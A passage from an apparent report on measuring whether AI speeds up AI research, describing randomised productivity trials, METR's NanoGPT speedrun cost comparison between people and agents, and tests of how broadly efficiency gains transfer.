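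Cunningham and colleagues propose estimating ε with a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity. For example, a company could randomly assign each researcher one of two successive models and compare how much research the two groups complete. The company would also have to measure how much those gains raise total research effort, since the condition depends on that.

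METR has compared what people and agents achieve for the same money on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that METR estimated a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, for each 1% gain in speed. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on improving an already highly optimised version, and found that agents had made only small contributions so far. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether agents make more progress per dollar over time.

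These experiments would measure breadth only if researchers also tested the resulting methods in domains that the search did not use. They could record how much each doubling of efficiency improves performance in those domains. If the improvement shrinks from one doubling to the next, *s* is negative, and the feedback would have to be stronger to produce a broad acceleration.
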